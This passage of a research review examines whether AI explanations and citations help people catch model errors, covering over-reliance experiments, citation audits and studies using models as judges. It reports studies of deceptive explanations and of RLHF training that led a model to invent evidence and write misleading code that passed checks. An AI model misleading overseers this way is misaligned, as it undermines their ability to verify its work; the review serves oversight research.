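| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

None of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

Participants said they based their decisions on the evidence more often than on anything else. Some used the explanation to find the model's mistakes. "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic," one wrote. The evidence could also mislead them. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

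Every group in the experiment had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether access to evidence makes explanations safe. Si and colleagues' results, though from small groups of 16, count against the idea that it does. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both its explanation and the paragraphs were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who had only the paragraphs.

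The evidence may have been easier to use in Warren and colleagues' study, where participants had two documents and an explanation that pointed to the relevant parts. Si and colleagues' participants had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, and for almost a fifth of the claims the paragraphs lacked some of the information needed to reach a verdict. Kim and colleagues' participants had to follow a link to another website to see the evidence, and in about three-quarters of cases they didn't.

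The task was also different, because participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Warren and colleagues switched to this task after finding that pilot participants, when asked whether each claim was true, often read the documents and ignored the AI. Someone who doubted a verdict could choose more research without committing to the opposite verdict, whereas participants in the other studies had to call the answer right or wrong. People could also see from the percentage when the AI was less certain. They used 62.6 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 percent of those with low certainty.

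Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when they are compared on the same terms. In three of them, one group saw an answer with an explanation, another group saw the same answer without one, and both groups had the same access to evidence. The table shows how much the explanation changed the share of answers people accepted, in percentage points.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
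|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanation | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, without links | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | +6.5 | +8.7 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the verdict | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the uncertainty | −1.4 | −3.4 |

In all three studies, over-reliance was about 4 to 9 points higher when an explanation argued for the answer. Warren and colleagues' result was not significant by itself, but it is consistent with the other two. The much larger differences come from Irons and colleagues, who compared people given an explanation with people given the article, and from Si and colleagues, who compared them with people given passages or no help. Explanations therefore seem to do the most harm when they replace evidence that people would otherwise have read.

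Warren and colleagues' participants were much less likely to open all the documents when they had an explanation, even though the evidence was one click away. Their decisions did not get significantly worse, perhaps because the explanations reported the documents' contents well enough. But an explanation that misquoted a document would be most dangerous to readers who didn't open it. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

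The reader's own knowledge also matters. Palod and colleagues asked people before each answer whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged R1's answer correctly 80 percent of the time without any explanation, and none of the explanations raised that figure. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7 percent of the time with the answer alone, 51.2 percent with a one-sided explanation and 58.9 percent with a trace. The groups were small and based on people's own assessments, so the exact figures are unreliable. They suggest that the same explanation would affect experts and novices differently, but none of the experiments in this section tested professionals at their own work.

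### Arguments for and against as a remedy

Giving people the case against an answer as well as the case for it reduced over-reliance in both studies that tried it. However, it also makes people less willing to accept right answers.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the model is right. In Si and colleagues' experiment, replacing a one-sided explanation with two opposing arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the gain and the loss balance when

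14*p* = 21(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.60. A model that is right more than 60 percent of the time would leave people with more correct decisions if it gave one-sided explanations. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' figures gives 64 percent. Both estimates assume that people would treat right and wrong answers in the same way whatever the model's accuracy.

Many models now do far better than that on the tasks people give them. If a model were right 90 percent of the time, Si and colleagues' figures imply that opposing arguments would prevent about 2 mistakes in every 100 decisions and cause about 13 new ones. Showing them would make sense only if accepting a wrong answer did at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for a quiz question.

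Some of the loss in Si and colleagues' experiment may instead have occurred because people who read the opposing arguments did not see ChatGPT's own verdict, so they couldn't adopt it when they were unsure. Palod and colleagues' participants did see the model's answer, and their loss on right answers was smaller, about 6 points.

People most often chose between the arguments by deciding which was more convincing. This can fail when a model argues well for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third for wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but asserted that he was third when arguing for it. A reader with only the two arguments could see that they disagreed but could not tell which was right.

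In about a quarter of cases, people decided by noticing that both arguments reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side and wrote that a claim was true when asked to refute it. This was a useful clue in 2023, but a model that can argue for anything would not provide it. The lack of this clue may be why Parrish and colleagues' readers did no better when they saw opposing arguments written by people than when they saw quotations alone.

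The case against an answer can also be too general to help a reader judge it. R1 correctly evaluated an integral in one of Palod and colleagues' problems. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes in the calculation, such as forgetting to halve a result, but didn't identify any that R1 had made. Such a list would fit almost any answer to the problem, so it makes readers more cautious without giving them a reason to doubt a wrong answer more than a right one.

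### Layouts that make errors easier to find

Changing how the reasoning is displayed may help people without adding any new argument. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) presented solutions to school mathematics problems in four layouts. The first was ordinary text. The second highlighted the important numbers and showed one step at a time. The third set the steps out like lines of a computer program. The fourth was a graph, with a box for each quantity and lines for the operations that connect them.

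One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, where each tile measures 6 inches. The solution has to convert 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiply them to get 50 square feet. A reader can easily miss a conversion mistake in a paragraph, but the graph shows each conversion separately, so the reader can check it without keeping the other steps in mind.

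The researchers used solutions with nine kinds of planted error, including wrong calculations, missing steps, wrong units and invented facts. They asked 125 undergraduates whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| | Text | Highlighted steps | Program | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
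| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than text on the first two measures, but did not differ significantly from each other in how many solutions people judged correctly. The other layouts did not differ significantly from text in time.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected every one would have scored 90 percent, better than the average for any layout. The results also give no separate figure for correct solutions, so some layouts may only have made students more suspicious. The second row is more convincing because a student can't locate the wrong step just by rejecting everything. However, the paper reports exactly the same overall statistical test result for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, which is very unlikely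 to be correct for all three.

These students could have solved the problems themselves. They mainly struggled to keep track of the steps, and a better layout made that easier. A graph would probably help Palod and colleagues' participants less, because many of them would not have known whether a step in an integral was valid, however clearly it was shown. A graph also cannot help readers spot a false premise that they have no way to look up.

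### Deception and training for approval

In most of these experiments, the model wasn't specifically trained to fool the people judging its explanations. Explanations designed to mislead can do so more often. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI Systems* (2024), Danry and colleagues showed nearly 1,200 people true and false news headlines with an AI's verdict on each. One group saw only the verdict, without an explanation. When the verdict was wrong, adding a deceptive explanation increased people's belief in false headlines, and weakened their belief in true ones, more than the verdict did alone.

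Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from deceptive explanations. But people found these explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the verdict, which fits the evidence about contradictions. Readers can often reject a bad argument when its fault is visible in the text, but they have much more trouble rejecting a valid argument from a false premise.

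A model can also become more misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models by rewarding them for responses that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects people's ability to find mistakes. They asked people to judge answers that a model gave before and after the training, allowing 3 to 10 minutes for each. In one task, the model answered questions about the same long stories that Parrish and colleagues had used. In the other, it wrote computer programs.

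The training made the model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the questions about stories and 18.3 percent for the programs. The trained model defended wrong answers about the stories by selecting or inventing evidence and making consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Some of its faulty programs passed the tests people wrote to check them, and its code was harder to read.

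These explanations could do well on several of the usual criteria because they supported the answer, added information and cited what looked like specific evidence. The rates at which people accepted wrong answers in this section's experiments are specific to the models tested. A newer model with different training could be right more often but harder to catch when it is wrong, so developers would need to repeat the measurement with the new model's wrong answers.

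## Audits of cited evidence and of whether readers open it

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained for human approval learned to support wrong answers with evidence it had selected or invented. Readers can catch invented evidence by opening the source, which is the main reason to want explanations that cite specific evidence. This check only works if the citations are sound and readers open them.

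Suppose a model writes that mushrooms keep for 5 to 7 days at 1.5 °C and links to the UC Davis storage guide. The link might not work, or the guide might give a different figure. The model might have drawn the figure from its training texts and added the link afterwards. Even if the citation is good, the reader might never open it.

### Whether the source exists

A link to the guide could be dead because UC Davis has moved the page, or because the model made up a plausible address for a page that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, told these cases apart without using a model as a judge. Their program requested each page and looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and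 as invented if it had none.

The researchers tested links that ten systems included in their answers to 100 research questions. Eight were models that could search the web, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 links, although the paper's abstract gives 53,090. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Links | Dead | Invented |
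|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with search (10.7 percent compared with 4.8 percent). But they tested only two agents, and the whole difference comes from Google's, because OpenAI's invented fewer links than the average model with search.

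The archive is also incomplete, so a real page that it never saved counts as invented. For this reason, it is too confident to call the rates lower bounds, as the paper does. Stale links are a different problem, because they suggest that the model found a real page. Four of OpenAI's models had no stale links, which may mean that they wrote some addresses without looking them up.

In a second test, three newer models answered questions from experts in 32 fields and produced 168,021 links. The share of dead links was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in healthcare.

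Developers can fix most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for testing links and had them correct their own answers to 435 of the questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, 11 percent were dead, so the true rates after correction were probably between 1 and 3 percent.

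### Whether the source supports the claim

A link can work and lead to a page on the right subject but still not support the claim. For example, the model might write that mushrooms keep for 5 to 7 days "in the refrigerator" and link to the UC Davis guide. The guide is about storing mushrooms and gives that figure, but only for 1.5 °C, which is colder than many home refrigerators.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They had 14 models search the web and write reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table gives results for seven of the 14 models.

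| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and led to relevant pages, but those pages supported fewer than half of its claims. A reader who opened a page only to check that it was on topic would miss most of these failures. The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but a claim can be true even if the cited page does not support it.

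Several features of the method may make the citations look worse than they are. The judge compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail both comparisons. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been meant for only some of them. When judging relevance, the judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If it was given the same extract when checking facts, it would have missed any support further down the page.

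Onweller and colleagues adjusted the fact-checking judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. That is a small sample for a test of 14 models, so the large gap between relevance and support is more reliable than the exact ranking of the models.

More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine accurately. Some of the drop could come from the judging method, if longer searches led to more sentences that drew on several pages.

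Research agents pass information along a chain, which is part of the problem. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems in which several models divide the work. One model might read the mushroom guide, another take notes on it, and a third, called the orchestrator, write the report from the notes. The temperature or the citation could be lost at any step.

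The researchers first measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have one supporting them. They then traced each failure back through the system's records to the model that introduced it. Some failures were fabrications, where the model's input did not fully support what it wrote. In the others, the input supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete.

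| System | Citation recall | Share of failures that were fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

When a reader opens a cited page and can't find the claim, the likely reason depends on the system. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the information was usually somewhere in the material the model had received. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the original documents. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

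The system's structure mattered too. Models made relatively few mistakes when they summarized one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8 percent of extracts from single documents had problems, compared with 62 percent of sentences in summaries of several documents. Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes separately: giving AI-Q's orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, and telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

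Hirsch and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5 mini, as the judge. Its verdicts matched people's on 76 percent of 50 sentences from AI-Q, which is reasonable for a choice among six labels but still leaves many errors. The differences between the three systems are much too large for these errors to explain, but the exact share of each kind of failure is uncertain.

### Whether the model used the source

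Even if the link works and the guide does say 5 to 7 days at 1.5 °C, the model may have produced the figure from memory and then looked for a page that agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot meet the last condition.

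As with other kinds of faithfulness, this matters less for checking one answer than for deciding whether to trust the model with more documents. If UC Davis revised the guide, a model that relied on its memory could keep giving the old figure while citing the new guide.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took a few words from one of its answers, added them to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. In the mushroom example, this would be like pasting "5 to 7 days" at the end of a page on growing mushrooms. A model that cited sources for their content should not switch to citing that page.

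The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57 percent for relevant documents the model had not cited before, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the 30 to 37 percent of cases in which the model did not repeat the original statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control by comparing each result with what the model cited when nothing had been planted. The control mattered most for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited 79 to 90 percent of these after the planting, but it had cited all of them before, so the researchers counted only citations attached to the same claim.

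In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though it still had the article.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers built from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers. All four received the same five passages for each question. The table shows how often each moved its citation to a relevant passage with planted words. The first three collections use Wikipedia and the fourth uses other web pages.

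| Collection | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers left citation faithfulness about the same. The only significant change was a decline for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also didn't let the agents run their own searches, which they had learned to do in training. The result makes sense because the reward depended mainly on the final answer and never on whether the citation was correct.

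These experiments show that models choose citations partly by matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from memory. The model may have learned Ledger's role from the article and then picked the wrong passage to cite. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in a passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answered from memory by changing the facts in the passages. If the figure in the mushroom guide was changed to 12 to 14 days, a model that used the guide would give the new figure, and one that relied on memory would still answer 5 to 7. In their main test, 1.2 percent of claims came from memory for the smallest of five Qwen models, 13.3 percent for the largest, and 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family.

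How often a model answers from memory depends on how believable the false fact is. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, one Qwen model answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time, and 16.3 percent of the time when the shift was 120 to 200 years. The largest Qwen model often gave the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong. The test measures what models do when a source conflicts with their memory, and is weaker evidence of how often they use memory when the two agree. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

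The four larger models cited a source for 89 to 100 percent of the claims that came from memory, about as often as they did for other claims. A missing citation is therefore not a useful sign that a claim came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks could not tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in this experiment they had removed the original fact from every passage, so no citation could agree. The result is better evidence that the automatic checkers were weak, since a person comparing the two dates would see the conflict. The explanation does apply to ordinary use, where the source and the model's memory often agree and even a perfect support check would find nothing wrong.

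### Whether the reader looks

Citations can increase trust even if nobody reads the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five numbered citations. Some of the citations were relevant web pages that the researchers found by searching for the answer after ChatGPT wrote it, and the rest were random links from other people's questions.

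Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, and that people trusted answers with valid citations about 0.27 points more than answers with random ones.

The second finding is puzzling because the citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and people could not tell a valid citation from a random one without moving the mouse over the number. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. So few checks could hardly explain a 0.27-point difference across all the answers. The people in the two groups may have differed in how much they trusted answers. The experiment gives better evidence that the mere presence of citations raises trust.

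The 9.8 percent figure also overstates how often people checked the evidence. Ding and colleagues counted an answer as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. Hovering doesn't show that the person opened the page or read it. In the mushroom example, the reader would see that the link led to UC Davis but not what temperature the guide gave.

People had less trust in the answers they checked than in the ones they didn't. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or they may have become suspicious after seeing the address. The experiment can't tell which. They also had little reason to check, since they had chosen the questions themselves and lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer.

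Other studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, have also found that few people look at the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems and recorded how often they hovered over and clicked on the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. The sample is tiny, but these students had a reason to look at the sources and still seldom opened them.

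The rate is even lower in everyday searching. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used browsing records, found that people clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of visits to pages with a Google AI summary. Most of them probably wanted a quick answer and had no duty to check it, so this figure is a poor guide to how a professional reviewer would behave.

Checking only some citations can still be worthwhile. Suppose a report makes 20 claims and the cited sources fail to support half of them, which is close to GPT-5.4's rate. A reviewer who picks two claims at random and reads their sources carefully has a 76 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. Finding one would be a good reason to distrust the report, although most of the unsupported claims would remain undiscovered. But the reviewer has to read enough of each source to compare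 it with the claim, so hovering over the citation or glancing at the source's topic is not enough.

### Displays that pair each claim with its passage

If readers don't open sources because it takes too much effort, an interface could show them the evidence alongside the answer. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a design that splits a sentence into separate claims and shows excerpts from the sources that support or contradict each one. For the sentence about refrigerated mushrooms, a reader could see the storage time and temperature without searching the guide.

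*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display with 26 researchers at NASA. The participants edited drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, and they could ask a model questions about the papers. The display split the model's replies into claims and matched them with claims and evidence in the papers. It also marked unsupported claims and showed what the replies had left out. Each participant did one task with this display and another with a simpler one, which showed the source passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

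| | Simpler display | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail than with the simpler display and found PaperTrail significantly harder to use, but they kept about as much of the model's draft. With the simpler display, people who trusted the model more changed less of the text (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

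More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and some found the system slow and the screen cluttered. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and spend less time checking. Reviewers with heavy workloads may well do the same.

Behavior may also have stayed the same because PaperTrail showed evidence for the model's replies to questions, while the participants were editing a separate draft written in advance. Someone could lose trust in the replies without learning which sentences of the draft were wrong. The display also made mistakes. In tests on two collections of scientific texts, its method for finding claims recovered 62 and 88 percent of the reference claims, so a missing match did not always mean that the paper lacked support.

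The experiment doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors, because the similarity measure counts changed words, not corrected mistakes. Someone who rewrote every sentence but kept a false figure would appear less reliant on the draft than someone who corrected only that figure. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), which compared four ways of showing sources to people writing essays, has a similar limitation. Participants used about 5.5 citations per essay whichever display they had, but this count doesn't measure whether the sources supported what they wrote. A more useful test would be to plant unsupported claims in a text and count how many of them people find with each display, as Zhou and colleagues did with errors in mathematical solutions.

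## Studies that use models as readers of explanations

Counting how many errors people find takes many readers, and researchers need new ones for every model or display they want to compare. Many researchers therefore use model readers, which are language models that judge explanations in place of people. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models. Its three model readers made about 21,000 judgments of answers with explanations, while its 19 students made about 300 in total.

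This approach assumes that an explanation that helps or misleads a model would do the same to a person. One reason to doubt this is the nonsensical explanation about embarrassment that may have helped BERT. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that models' evaluations differed significantly from people's on most of its measures, and concluded that models can complement human judges but not replace them.

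### A score for exposing errors

Zhu and colleagues measure whether an explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which REV does not measure. A reader judges each answer without its explanation and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the explanation. For each group, they calculate the share of answers that the reader judges correctly with the explanation. The balanced verifiability score is the mean of these four shares.

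Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. The table shows how a reader might judge them.

| The answer is | Without the explanation, the reader | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | accepted it | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | rejected it | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Right | rejected it | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right | accepted it | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |

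The score is (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 1.00) ÷ 4 = 0.70. The explanations raised the reader's overall accuracy from 82 to 89 percent, but the reader rejected only 11 of the 20 wrong answers, down from 12. The balanced score gives this failure more weight because it counts the 20 wrong answers as much as the 80 right ones.

A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, because two of the shares are 0 and the other two are 1. A reader who ignores the explanations and repeats the earlier judgments also scores 0.5, so a higher score means the reader did better than both. A drawback of the equal weighting is that if a model is almost always right, half of its score depends on a handful of wrong answers.

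### The check against students

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for people, using 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, ten from each cell. They admitted only students who had passed a test of judging similar solutions. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight different answers with them.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
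| Students' accuracy | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Model readers' accuracy, no room to reason first | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Model readers' accuracy, with room to reason first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The explanations did not help the students, who could mostly judge the answers without them. They may not have hurt either, since a difference of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance with about 150 judgments in each condition. Explanations helped the model readers a lot when the models had to reply at once, but much less when they could first work through the problem.

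Zhu and colleagues then used the settings in which the models behaved most like the students. The models could reason before judging an answer without an explanation, but had to judge immediately when the answer came with one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the students was 0.48 for answers without explanations and 0.50 for answers with them.

The paper calls this high agreement, but most of it is explained by the readers' accuracy. Half of the 40 answers were right and half were wrong. Assuming that each reader made mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, two readers this accurate would be expected to reach agreement of about 0.47 and 0.43 even if their mistakes were unrelated. The model readers were about as accurate as the students, but the check gives little evidence that the same explanations misled both.

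Settings also affect the score. A model reader might work through a problem and reject a wrong answer, then accept the same answer when shown the explanation because it no longer has room to work through the problem. This error would count against the explanation.

### Stronger models and preference training

The more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores, because readers caught fewer of their wrong answers. The table shows four of the seven models on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MMLU (exam questions). The middle columns give the share of wrong answers that readers rejected when they had the explanation.

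| Collection and model | Model's accuracy | Rejected, if accepted without the explanation | Rejected, if also rejected without it | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 46.9% | 72.3% | 0.760 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 59.5% | 76.4% | 0.804 |
| GSM8K, Grok-4 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 50.0% | 0.627 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 7.3% | 26.3% | 0.569 |
| MMLU, OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% | 0.654 |
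| MMLU, Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% | 0.629 |
| MMLU, Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% | 0.539 |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% | 0.563 |

Zhu and colleagues used only 200 questions from each collection. DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the GSM8K questions wrong, so its figures there are very rough. The MMLU results are more reliable because they include about 33 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3 and 57 from Grok-4. One exception to the trend is Llama4-Maverick on the competition mathematics problems, where it was right 90 percent of the time and had the highest balanced score of all seven models, 0.833.

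The researchers also followed two small models through their training. One stage was preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of responses and train it to favor the preferred one. This raised the accuracy of one model, Tulu3.1-8B, on GSM8K from 65.9 to 82.2 percent. But when readers saw its explanations for wrong answers they had accepted without one, they rejected 60.2 percent of those answers, down from 71.7 percent before preference training.

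That drop is weak evidence by itself. The paper's tables give 65.6, 50.6 and 42.4 percent for the finished version of the same model in the same cell and collection, so the figure varies between analyses by more than it fell. The pattern across all the results, which cover two models and four collections, is more convincing. After the models' preference training, readers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers in 14 of 16 cells and accepted a larger share of right answers in 14 of 16. Readers had become more willing to accept the models' answers, right or wrong, much as people did in Wen and colleagues' study of training for human approval. The balanced score rose in six of the eight comparisons because the gains on right answers outweighed the losses on wrong ones.

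### Subtler errors or more convincing prose

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every explanation more fluent and so removes clues that an answer is wrong. Another possibility is that stronger models make subtler errors. Tulu3.1-8B got about half as many GSM8K problems wrong after preference training. If it had learned to avoid its most obvious mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to catch even if its explanations were no more fluent.

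In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems and check each other's solutions. The checkers rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them. Wrong solutions to hard problems were not consistently harder to catch than wrong solutions to easy ones, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise just because stronger models fail on harder problems. But stronger models' wrong solutions may differ in both the mistake and the writing, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two.

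Rewriting the same solution in a different style comes closer to separating the effects of style and reasoning. Zhu and colleagues told a model to rewrite explanations in three styles without changing the answer or the reasoning. On GSM8K, all three styles made readers 6 to 19 points less likely to catch wrong answers that they had accepted without an explanation, and this held for explanations from three models. Style can therefore hide errors, unless the rewriting model also smoothed over faulty steps against its instructions. On the competition problems, the same rewrites had small and mixed effects on how often readers caught such answers.

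In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models labeled classroom conversations and explained their labels. The wording of an explanation helped predict whether the label was right. The paper suggests that the wording becomes less useful for this as models become more fluent, because their wrong explanations start to resemble right ones.

Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain mistakes (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024), which would be about 13 in a sample of 200. If the answer key is wrong and a model gives the right answer, a reader who accepts it counts as having been fooled. This would affect strong models most. Thirteen such questions could make up over a third of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers on MMLU, but at most 15 percent of OLMo2-7B's. But mislabeled questions can't explain every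 failure. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 collections to remove such mistakes and found that leading models still failed some simple problems (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025).

An overseer is less likely to spot a stronger model's mistake from its explanation, whether the errors are subtler or the prose is smoother. The cause matters more to developers, who could change a misleading style through training. If the errors themselves are subtle, however, reviewers will need information that the explanation doesn't contain.

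### Rewriting explanations to help readers

The three styles were meant to make checking easier. One set out the reasoning in numbered steps, one used more formal and precise language, and one removed restatements and filler while keeping every step. The third style directly tests the criterion against restating the input. It lowered all three models' balanced scores for finding mistakes on GSM8K, by 0.058 to 0.080, and made little difference on the competition problems.

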